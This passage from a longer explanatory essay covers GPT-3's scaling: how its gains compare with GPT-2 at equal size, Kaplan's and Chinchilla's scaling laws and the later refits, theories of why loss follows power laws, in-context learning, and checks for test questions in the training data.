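| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million | 1.2 × 10²² |
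| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The 1.3-billion-parameter model and the largest model both had better data and a longer context than GPT-2, so those changes cannot explain anything that only the largest can do. Brown and colleagues found that scores rose fairly smoothly with size on most tasks. This supports the importance of size much more strongly than GPT-3 beating GPT-2 does.

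The recipe stayed nearly fixed, but batch size, learning rate, and the balance between depth and width changed with the number of parameters. These adjustments were meant to let each model train well, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that a network's exact shape makes little difference to its loss, so the adjustments probably do not explain the results.

A more important limit is that compute rose in step with parameters, because every model was trained on the same amount of text. The series therefore cannot show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have performed better for the same compute. The model sizes are also unevenly spaced. Up to the seventh model, each has about two to three times as many parameters as the one before, but the eighth has 13 times as many as the seventh. If an ability appears only in the largest model, the series cannot show whether it would have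 emerged gradually or suddenly at sizes in between.

Radford and colleagues had already run a smaller version of this experiment with GPT-2. They trained four models on WebText, with 117 million to 1.54 billion parameters, and reported that larger ones did better across tasks. The largest GPT-3 model had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with 13 times for GPT-2.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3 at the same size

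The series also makes it possible to estimate how much the other changes contributed, because GPT-3 XL, with 1.3 billion parameters, is slightly smaller than GPT-2. On LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word, the published scores are 63.2% for GPT-2 and 63.6% for GPT-3 XL with no examples in the prompt. Taken at face value, these nearly equal scores suggest that only size mattered.

However, the two models were tested differently. GPT-2 often predicted a word that could continue the sentence but not end it, so Radford and colleagues added a filter that ruled out common words unlikely to come last. Brown and colleagues mention such filters only as an earlier remedy and appear not to have used one. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.7%, 11 points below GPT-3 XL.

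EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with the same software and published the results with its own model in *GPT-J 6B*. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 models under names such as Babbage and Davinci but did not at first disclose their sizes. EleutherAI inferred the sizes by matching test scores with those in the GPT-3 paper, which put Babbage at about 1.3 billion parameters. OpenAI's model index, as a user quotes it in the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, also lists Babbage as the nearest match to the 1-billion-parameter research model.

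The other tests in the table require a model to work out what a pronoun or blank refers to (Winogrande), choose a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and apply everyday physical knowledge (PIQA). The last column gives the share of the gain from GPT-2 to Davinci that Babbage had already achieved.

| Test | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Babbage (about 1.3 billion) | Davinci (175 billion) | Share of gain at equal size |
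|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 51.2% | 62.4% | 75% | 47% |
| Winogrande | 59.4% | 59.0% | 72% | none |
| HellaSwag | 50.9% | 54.5% | 78% | 13% |
| PIQA | 70.8% | 75.5% | 80% | 51% |

Nearly all the improvement on Winogrande and HellaSwag came with size, but about half the improvement on LAMBADA and PIQA appeared before the model got any bigger. Babbage is an imperfect stand-in for GPT-3 XL, since OpenAI may have adjusted the models it sold, but its scores are within about a point of that model's published scores on all four tests.

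Perplexity on LAMBADA shows a similar result and does not depend on the filter. The papers' results can be compared at four model sizes. The last column shows the difference in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

| Approximate parameters | GPT-2 series | GPT-3 series | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 35.1 | 18.6 | 0.64 |
| 350 million | 15.6 | 9.1 | 0.54 |
| 760 million | 10.9 | 6.5 | 0.51 |
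| 1.3 to 1.5 billion | 8.6 | 5.4 | 0.46 |

The newer recipe was better at every size, but by less as the models grew. Going from GPT-3 XL to the full GPT-3 lowered the loss by a further 0.60, to a perplexity of 3.0. Changes other than parameter count therefore account for somewhat less than half of the total improvement on this measure. The two papers may have prepared the passages differently. EleutherAI measured a perplexity of 10.6 for GPT-2, while Radford and colleagues reported 8.6.

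Books in the training data may explain some of the gap at equal size. LAMBADA passages come from novels, and books made up about 16% of GPT-3's training text, whereas GPT-2's consisted of web pages. GPT-3's longer context is an unlikely cause, because the passages are short enough for either model. Longer training may also have helped. Radford and colleagues noted that GPT-2 was still improving when they stopped training it, and they did not report how many tokens it had processed. Any gain from longer training counts as an effect of scale, which includes data and compute as well as parameters, so better data alone probably accounts for only part of the gap.

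The models are harder to compare on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-2 got 4.1% right with some sample questions and answers in its prompt. GPT-3 XL, which is about the same size as GPT-2, got 9.7% with 64 examples, and the full GPT-3 got 29.9%. By these scores, about a fifth of the gain came without an increase in size. But the number of examples may have differed, the questions came from different parts of the dataset, and only GPT-3 had trained on Wikipedia, which contains the answers.

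EleutherAI's own models also show how much the training recipe matters. GPT-Neo 1.3B used more training compute than GPT-3 XL but scored only 57.2% on LAMBADA and did worse than GPT-2 on Winogrande. EleutherAI's later GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, came within two points of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all four tests, so an outside group could roughly match GPT-3 at that size without OpenAI's data.

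All these estimates measure the recipe's effect at small sizes. Nobody has reported training a 175-billion-parameter model on GPT-2's recipe, so the effect at full size is unknown. GPT-3's architecture differed from GPT-2's mainly in size. The share of the performance improvement that size explains varies by test, and on some tests it is only about half.

### "Just a bigger GPT-2"

The lack of a new design left one early reader unimpressed. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who had used GPT-2 heavily and written about transformers, posted *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* in late May, just after the paper's release. The blogger argued that GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance because it revealed what much larger transformers could do, but that everyone knew this by 2020, which made GPT-3 "the furthest thing from a fundamental advance". Three models with 8 to 17 billion parameters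 had appeared in between, and nostalgebraist thought any of them deserved the name GPT-3 as much. The blogger also complained that the paper devoted too much space to standard language tests and too little to whether the model really learned from examples in its prompt.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter on LessWrong, replied that GPT-3 was important because it repeated GPT-2's design. He argued that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that the same architecture would gain more impressive and more general abilities as it grew, and that GPT-3 had confirmed this. The writer of another comment had heard of the earlier large models but half expected some hidden obstacle. After GPT-3, this writer's rough confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from 60% to 90%, but their probability of being within five years of some form of transformative AI rose only from about 20% to 30%.

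A third commenter, dxu, asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted beforehand for a 175-billion-parameter model. nostalgebraist replied that extending the existing trend would have predicted better language modelling and similar gains on other tasks. dxu objected that this amounted to expecting trends to persist "to some (unknown) degree", and that almost any result looks unsurprising afterwards if nobody has predicted its size.

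The two sides almost entirely agreed about what OpenAI had built, but they disagreed about how sure a well-informed person should already have been. Kokotajlo had the better case on that point. The models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not form a controlled series, and some critics had taken the small gain from one model to the next as a sign that further scaling was not the way forward. A controlled series extending to ten times the size of the largest comparable model could have shown that these critics were right.

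In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but withdrew the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020, conceding that it was valuable to learn what happens after such a large jump in scale, even if the answer is nothing especially new. In the original post, nostalgebraist had treated it as settled that large transformers behave much like small ones. nostalgebraist still believed this but acknowledged that it had not been the consensus.

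## Why prediction error falls steadily as models grow

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its parameter count, training data or training compute. These laws were the best reason at the time to expect very large transformers to follow the same trends as small ones. Later researchers confirmed that loss falls smoothly with scale. They also found that the 2020 formulas were wrong about how to divide compute between a larger model and more text, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on too little text as a result.

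### The 2020 formulas

Kaplan and colleagues give one formula for each input:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training set, and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). N excludes the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, because the trend looked cleaner without them. Each formula applies only when the other inputs are not limiting the model's performance.

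To fit the parameter formula, the team trained models of many sizes on 23 billion tokens of web text, almost until they stopped improving. For the data formula, they trained one network of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of that text, stopping each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. For the compute formula, they found the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute, then corrected for having used the same batch size throughout. A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and its slope is the exponent, so fitting each formula amounted to drawing a line through the points.

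| Input | Range tested | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | 16% lower | 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 22 million to 23 billion | 20% lower | 1,500 times |
| Training compute | about eight orders of magnitude | 11% lower | 1 million times |

A power law therefore means diminishing returns, as the paper itself states, but of the steady kind and not a plateau.

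GPT-3 has about 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Raising 113 to the power −0.076 gives about 0.70, so the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower, 1.60 instead of 2.30. The formula applies to models trained on ample text until they stop improving, and GPT-3 was still improving when its training ended. On the Penn Tree Bank, the loss calculated from each model's perplexity fell only 16%, from 3.58 for GPT-2 to 3.02 for GPT-3. That collection also differs from the web text used to derive the formula, although Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained only on web pages improved at nearly the same rate on books and Wikipedia as on web text.

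### Size against shape

The same paper contains the most direct evidence that size mattered more than the details of a transformer's design. The team held the number of parameters fixed and varied the depth, the width, the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer) or the size of the small network in each layer. The loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. The clear exceptions were networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme ratios of depth to width. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's shape, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

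Because the curve is so shallow, a difference of a few percent in loss is more significant than it sounds. By the parameter formula, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 50% more parameters. Still, no reasonable change in shape affected the loss nearly as much as a hundredfold change in size. The shape experiments tested only transformers, so they don't show that design in general is unimportant. In the same study, LSTMs did worse than transformers on long passages.

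### Dividing compute between model and text

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By their estimate, ten times the compute should go to a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. They recommended stopping training while the loss was still about 10% above the level at which it would settle. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. For GPT-3's compute, their formula gives a best size of 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size, which is larger than GPT-3's 175 billion.

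Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their formulas could not all hold forever. If the amount of training text grows so slowly, the loss predicted by the compute formula must eventually fall below the lowest loss the data formula allows for that much text. The two predictions meet at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so it was already close to this contradiction, which had worried Irpan. Kaplan's team conjectured that a transformer at the crossing point might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

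The contradiction now looks more like a result of the advice to use so little text. If tokens grow as compute to the power 0.27, the loss in the data formula falls only as compute to the power −0.026 (0.095 × 0.27), much more slowly than the compute formula's −0.050. If tokens instead grow as the square root of compute, the data formula's exponent is −0.048, and the contradiction almost disappears.

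### The Chinchilla correction

The evidence for faster growth in text came from DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways.

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
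2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. When plotted against size, the losses for one budget form a valley, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text. The bottoms of the valleys gave an exponent of 0.49.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses, which gave 0.46.

The formula in the third method is

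L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D. For a compute budget C = 6 × N × D, the value of N that minimises the sum of these terms grows as C^(β/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, that exponent is one half, so N and D should grow at the same rate and the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that number at about 20 for budgets like their own.

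GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, was trained on about one, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. To test the new rule, DeepMind used the same amount of compute as for Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 subjects and lost in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

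This comparison used a single pair of large models, which differed in small ways besides size and amount of training text, including the optimizer. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on the loss comparisons. Even so, Chinchilla performed clearly better with a quarter of the parameters and equal compute. The lesson many readers drew from GPT-3, that size brings ability, is therefore wrong if size means only the number of parameters.

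### What the correction says about GPT-3

The fitted formula can be applied to GPT-3 by setting N to 175 billion and D to 300 billion. With the constants printed in the paper, it becomes

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. About four fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from too little text and only a fifth from too few parameters.

Those constants were faulty. Without access to the original data, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the Chinchilla paper's graphs. The printed formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the paper's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The reported margins of error were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about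 600,000 training runs to justify them.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. And the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up and so took them to be small enough already. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this. The refitted formula is

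L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it gives a best ratio of about 20, in agreement with the other methods.

| Predicted for GPT-3 | Original, rounded | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter term | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Data term | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Total loss | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Gain from doubling parameters | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
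| Gain from doubling tokens | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.030 |

The refit nearly halves the data term but doesn't change the conclusion. Doubling GPT-3's training text would have lowered its loss more than twice as much as doubling its parameters, for the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that a model of GPT-3's size should have trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as it did. By the 20-token rule, OpenAI should have used the compute it had to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

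Such a model would have had a loss only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than GPT-3's, because loss changes little with model size near the best size. OpenAI's choice wasted some compute and made GPT-3 over three times larger than it needed to be, and so more expensive to run. Small differences in loss can still matter. The refitted formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.03 below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

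### A floor under the loss

If the irreducible term is 1.82, a loss of 2.01 can never be halved, although the 2020 formula predicts that a million times more compute would halve it. But the part of the loss above this floor shrinks much faster than the total. With the refitted exponents and the best division of compute, it falls by a third for each tenfold increase in compute and by half for each fiftyfold increase.

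Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the loss's distance from its floor might be a better measure than the loss itself. If a string of random tokens were added to every passage, the loss would rise by a fixed amount even though the model had become no worse at language, and a given improvement would be a smaller percentage of the total. They knew that a floor must exist, but they saw no sign of it in their data and left it out of their equations.

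Leaving out the floor does little harm within the tested range and more harm outside it. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's with unlimited text, the refitted formula predicts a 12% lower loss, while the 2020 formula predicted 30%. The two papers used different text and tokens, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a formula without a floor will overstate gains far outside the tested range. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show the problem in six models from the Pythia series, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Dropping the floor cut the estimated exponent nearly in half and made the fit's squared error almost ten times larger.

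Nobody can measure the floor directly. The original and refitted estimates of it differ by about 0.12, nearly as much as GPT-3's whole data term in the refit. GPT-3's estimated distance from perfect prediction is therefore 0.31 under the original fit but 0.19 under the refit.

### Why the first estimate was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 error on the learning rate. In every run, Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule, which was planned for 130 billion tokens. A model evaluated before that point had not yet benefited from a low learning rate, so short runs looked worse than they would have on a schedule that matched their length.

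Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced the 2020 set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then made changes to it one after another. The best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the exponent in the table. Kaplan's team had measured an exponent of 0.88 and reduced it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size.

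| Set-up, with changes made in turn | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2020 set-up reproduced | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned for each model size, no schedule | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The schedule that DeepMind had suspected made little difference, and the final result did not require it. Leaving out the last layer, which computes the next-token probabilities, mattered more. This barely changes the compute count for a large model but understates it by about 90% for the smallest ones. The warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in the 2020 runs, so small models had to train on more text than was otherwise best for them just to complete it. Finally, a batch of half a million tokens is so large for a small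 model that training for the best length would take only a few hundred steps.

All three faults affected the smallest models most. This changed the slope of the line, so the error grew as people extended it to models like GPT-3.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation for much of the discrepancy. Kaplan's team left the token embeddings out of its parameter counts, which makes small models look far smaller than they are, so model size seems to grow faster than it does. One network shape in the 2020 study, with 2 layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embedding table. In GPT-3, that table holds less than half a percent of the parameters. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial results for 20 models in the 2020 size range, counted the parameters as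 Kaplan's team had, and got an exponent close to 0.73.

Barkeshli and colleagues confirmed this with real training runs on two-layer transformers. The exponent was 0.74 when they excluded embedding parameters from the model's size and close to one half when they included them. They did not have to change the learning-rate schedule. They suspect that training settings matter more in deeper networks, which would reconcile their result with that of Porian and colleagues.

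Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but this ratio ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that developers now train some small models on far more tokens per parameter because small models take less compute to run. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that researchers calibrated the formula behind the ratio on models trained on plentiful text with no repetition, so it may be unreliable when text is scarce.

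Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's separate exponents with the way Kaplan's team linked parameters and data. On one large set of training runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models' loss by about two thirds, though it barely helped with the most distant predictions. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the data exponent in DeepMind's results ranges from about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size, although the formula assumes a single value. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, warn that the equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. The smooth fall in loss is much better established than any particular exponent.

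### Why a power law at all

Engineers can use scaling laws without knowing why they hold. Weng's June 2026 review, *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, calls them "one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning" and treats them mainly as a tool for dividing compute between parameters and data. The reason they hold matters more for predicting how far GPT-3's trend would continue, because it could show where the trend must end.

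One family of theories attributes the power law to the data. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate facts, and that the k-th most common fact is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k². If a model with room for n facts learns the n most common, the total frequency of the facts it lacks is roughly proportional to 1/n, so a model ten times larger has about a tenth as much error from missing facts. If the frequencies fall more slowly, as 1/k^1.35, the error falls as 1/n^0.35, which is close to the fitted parameter exponent. Each increase in size helps less because the facts it adds are rarer.

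Word frequencies in language are uneven in the way this account needs. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a very simple model that predicts each word from the one before and has limited width for representing words. Assuming Zipf frequencies, the paper derives the familiar form of scaling law exactly, and measurements on two collections of real text closely matched it.

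Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent for real transformers without fitting any constant to the results. They used two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context. Roughly, it takes a lot of text to distinguish weak correlations between distant words from chance, so more data lets a model use longer contexts, which leave less uncertainty. The prediction matched training runs on two collections, TinyStories and WikiText. Both are tiny compared with GPT-3's training data, and the theory covers only the effect of data, not of parameters.

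Another explanation is geometric. If the data vary along d independent directions, we can think of a model as dividing the space of possible data into small regions and giving one answer in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many, so error falls as a power of model size, with a smaller exponent when d is larger. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a similar explanation, in which the exponent is roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of separate tokens do not obviously form a smooth space.

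A third approach, in Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, starts inside the network with superposition, in which a language model has to represent many more features than there are entries in each of its lists of numbers (the width). The features must share space and interfere with one another, which produces a loss inversely proportional to width. Extra layers reduce error mainly by averaging. If engineers increase width and depth together, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss inversely proportional to width falls as N^(−1/3). This exponent is again close to the fitted value of about 0.35, but the simple account of rare facts can produce the same number, so the match does not show which account is right.

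### Power laws from random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data need to contain a power law. They built a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing among the available links with equal probability. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point, as a language model predicts the next token. The points had similar numbers of links, so none came up very often or very rarely, as some words do under Zipf's law.

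The loss still followed a power law. As a function of the number of parameters, a power law fitted the loss with about a seventh of the squared error of an exponential curve, the main alternative tested. As a function of the amount of data, it had about one twenty-fourth of the exponential's squared error. The researchers then used the same kind of network on data that progressed in stages from simple sequences to real text.

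| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word pairs with the frequencies of real text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

As the sequences became more like language, extra parameters reduced the loss more slowly. The structure of language therefore seems to affect how steep the curve is, but a power law appears even without that structure. Theories based on word frequencies could still be correct, because word frequencies can be enough to produce a power law without being the only possible cause. Several causes may contribute in a real model.

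Learning a random graph amounts to filling in a table of probabilities, and simple counting gives an error that falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data. A power law in data is therefore unsurprising, though the measured exponent was 0.75 rather than 1. The effect of parameters is harder to explain. For a fixed amount of data, a larger network reaches a lower loss in the same number of training steps, and Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that training may find good solutions more easily in a larger network.

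If so, the parameter law partly describes current training methods, as well as what a small network can represent. Barkeshli and colleagues note that a perfect training method, tuned separately for every model size, might even remove the law. Their random-graph results depended on careful tuning, and their fitted exponents changed with the range of points they included in the fit.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and called the effects of model size and compute "especially mysterious". The effect of data is now better understood, at least for small datasets. But no theory yet predicts the exponent relating a large model's loss to its parameter count from measurements of its training text, or gives the loss at which the curve should bend.

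## How lower prediction error became new abilities

With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues extended the curve of loss against training compute by two orders of magnitude and saw only small deviations from a power law. But people wanted a larger model for its abilities, which improve with scale much less regularly than loss does.

### Why prediction can require skill

Some text is hard to predict without skills such as arithmetic, translation or inference. Take the sentence "The theatre sold 48 tickets on Friday and 76 on Saturday, a total of 124." A model that can't add might spread its probability evenly over 200 medium-sized numbers, which gives a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3, on the token "124". Adding correctly would bring that loss close to zero. Similarly, the ability to translate helps a model predict a web page that prints a paragraph in French and then in English, and simple inference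 helps it complete "All the shops close on Sundays, so when she arrived on Sunday the bakery was".

Training favours such skills because they lower the loss, but only weakly, since few tokens depend on any one skill. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by about 0.00005. A model can therefore gain an ability without a visible change in its loss curve. It may also learn a simpler substitute, such as memorising common sums or guessing that a bakery in a story is closed because bakeries in stories often are. Only a direct test can show whether the model has learned the skill or a substitute.

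### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning probably arises in a similar way. Many web pages repeat one task, as in a list of words with their translations or a page of quiz questions with answers. A model that works out the pattern from the first entries predicts the rest better.

Brown and colleagues describe this as one loop inside another. In the outer loop, pretraining, the parameters change and the model picks up a broad range of skills. In the inner loop, within a single passage, the parameters stay fixed and the examples influence the output only through attention. The model keeps nothing afterwards, so a user with the same task the next day has to supply the examples again.

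One of OpenAI's tests asks the model to restore words whose letters have moved around in a cycle. A complete prompt for it, with three examples instead of the hundred that OpenAI used, could read:

```
Put the letters back in their proper order.
ketmar = market
dowwin = window
netpla = planet
lyinevitab =
```

The right continuation is "inevitably". This prompt would be zero-shot with only the instruction, one-shot with one example, and few-shot with several. The few-shot column below shows results with a few dozen examples for the knowledge questions and 100 for the letter puzzles.

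| Test of the full GPT-3 | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Cycled letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Symbols inserted between letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Reversed words | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples in the prompt add little on TriviaQA, where the question makes the task clear and examples of other questions can't supply a missing answer. On the letter puzzles GPT-3 could solve, its success depended almost entirely on the examples. Brown and colleagues think the model learns these puzzles from the prompt, because they are too artificial to be common in the training text. In translation, 64 pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from, so the examples mostly indicate which of the model's existing skills to use.

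Examples in the prompt also show the model what form the answer should take. On LAMBADA, OpenAI gave GPT-3 several completed fill-in-the-blank passages instead of the word filter that GPT-2 had needed. This raised the full GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20, so the ability to use examples well also grows with model size. With the same format, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG.

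OpenAI also tried informal tasks. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence with the past tense "screeghed". It corrected several ungrammatical sentences after seeing one correction. In a sentence about renting a house, however, it dropped the word "cheap", which changed the meaning.

### Results by model size

Brown and colleagues trained eight models with the same recipe and averaged each model's accuracy over 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so the gap between them widened. They warn that the average is not a rigorous measure, but many individual tests show the same pattern.

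TriviaQA scores rose smoothly with model size. Given one example, the full model matched a fine-tuned system that could look up answers in an index of 21 million documents. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, it needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. Translation also improved smoothly with size, and was better into English than out of it, as expected from training text that was 93% English.

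Arithmetic was different. OpenAI wrote 2,000 problems of each type and counted only exactly correct answers.

| Few-shot arithmetic | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
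| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |

GPT-3 is unlikely to have solved three-digit arithmetic problems by memorising the answers. A search of its training text found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems used in the test and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests it was trying to calculate rather than recalling memorised answers.

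GPT-3 did worst on some tests of reading and comparison. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the items were chosen because language models got them wrong. The smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored about 33%, which is chance. The largest did better on the third round, closing almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system. On the high-school part of RACE, a collection of English exams, it scored 46.8%, compared with 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system. On QuAC, which consists of dialogues between a student and a teacher, it scored 44.3 out of 100, below even an early baseline. On WiC, where a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, about chance.

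Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 struggled to compare two passages because it reads from left to right, whereas comparison may require going back over the first passage. They suggested training an equally large model that uses context in both directions. For WiC, however, more scale was enough. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, scored above chance with about eight times GPT-3's training compute. PaLM's score jumped between its 62-billion-parameter version and this one, so other differences between PaLM and GPT-3 are unlikely to explain the improvement.

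### Test questions in the training data

A high score is weak evidence of ability if the model saw the questions during training, and OpenAI's faulty filter had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI therefore made a clean version of each test by removing every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. It removed shorter questions if they appeared there in full. It then compared GPT-3's scores on the clean and full versions.

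The check for overlap with the training text flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing them hardly changed most scores. In three reading tests, including QuAC, it flagged over 90% of the questions. The researchers checked some of these by hand and found that the training text contained the source passages but not the questions and answers. LAMBADA had substantial real overlap, yet the score on its unflagged examples was within half a percent of the full score.

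Two results looked more doubtful, and OpenAI marked both with an asterisk. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score fell by 3 points without the flagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may have been easier. The training text also contained 132 of the 273 puzzles in the original Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The score on that test fell by 2.6% without the flagged puzzles.

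The check searches for identical runs of words, so it misses reworded questions. It could also miss the benefit of memorisation if the clean questions were easier than the rest, but they would have to be easier on many tests at once. Memorised questions are therefore unlikely to account for most of GPT-3's gains.

### Emergent abilities and how to score them

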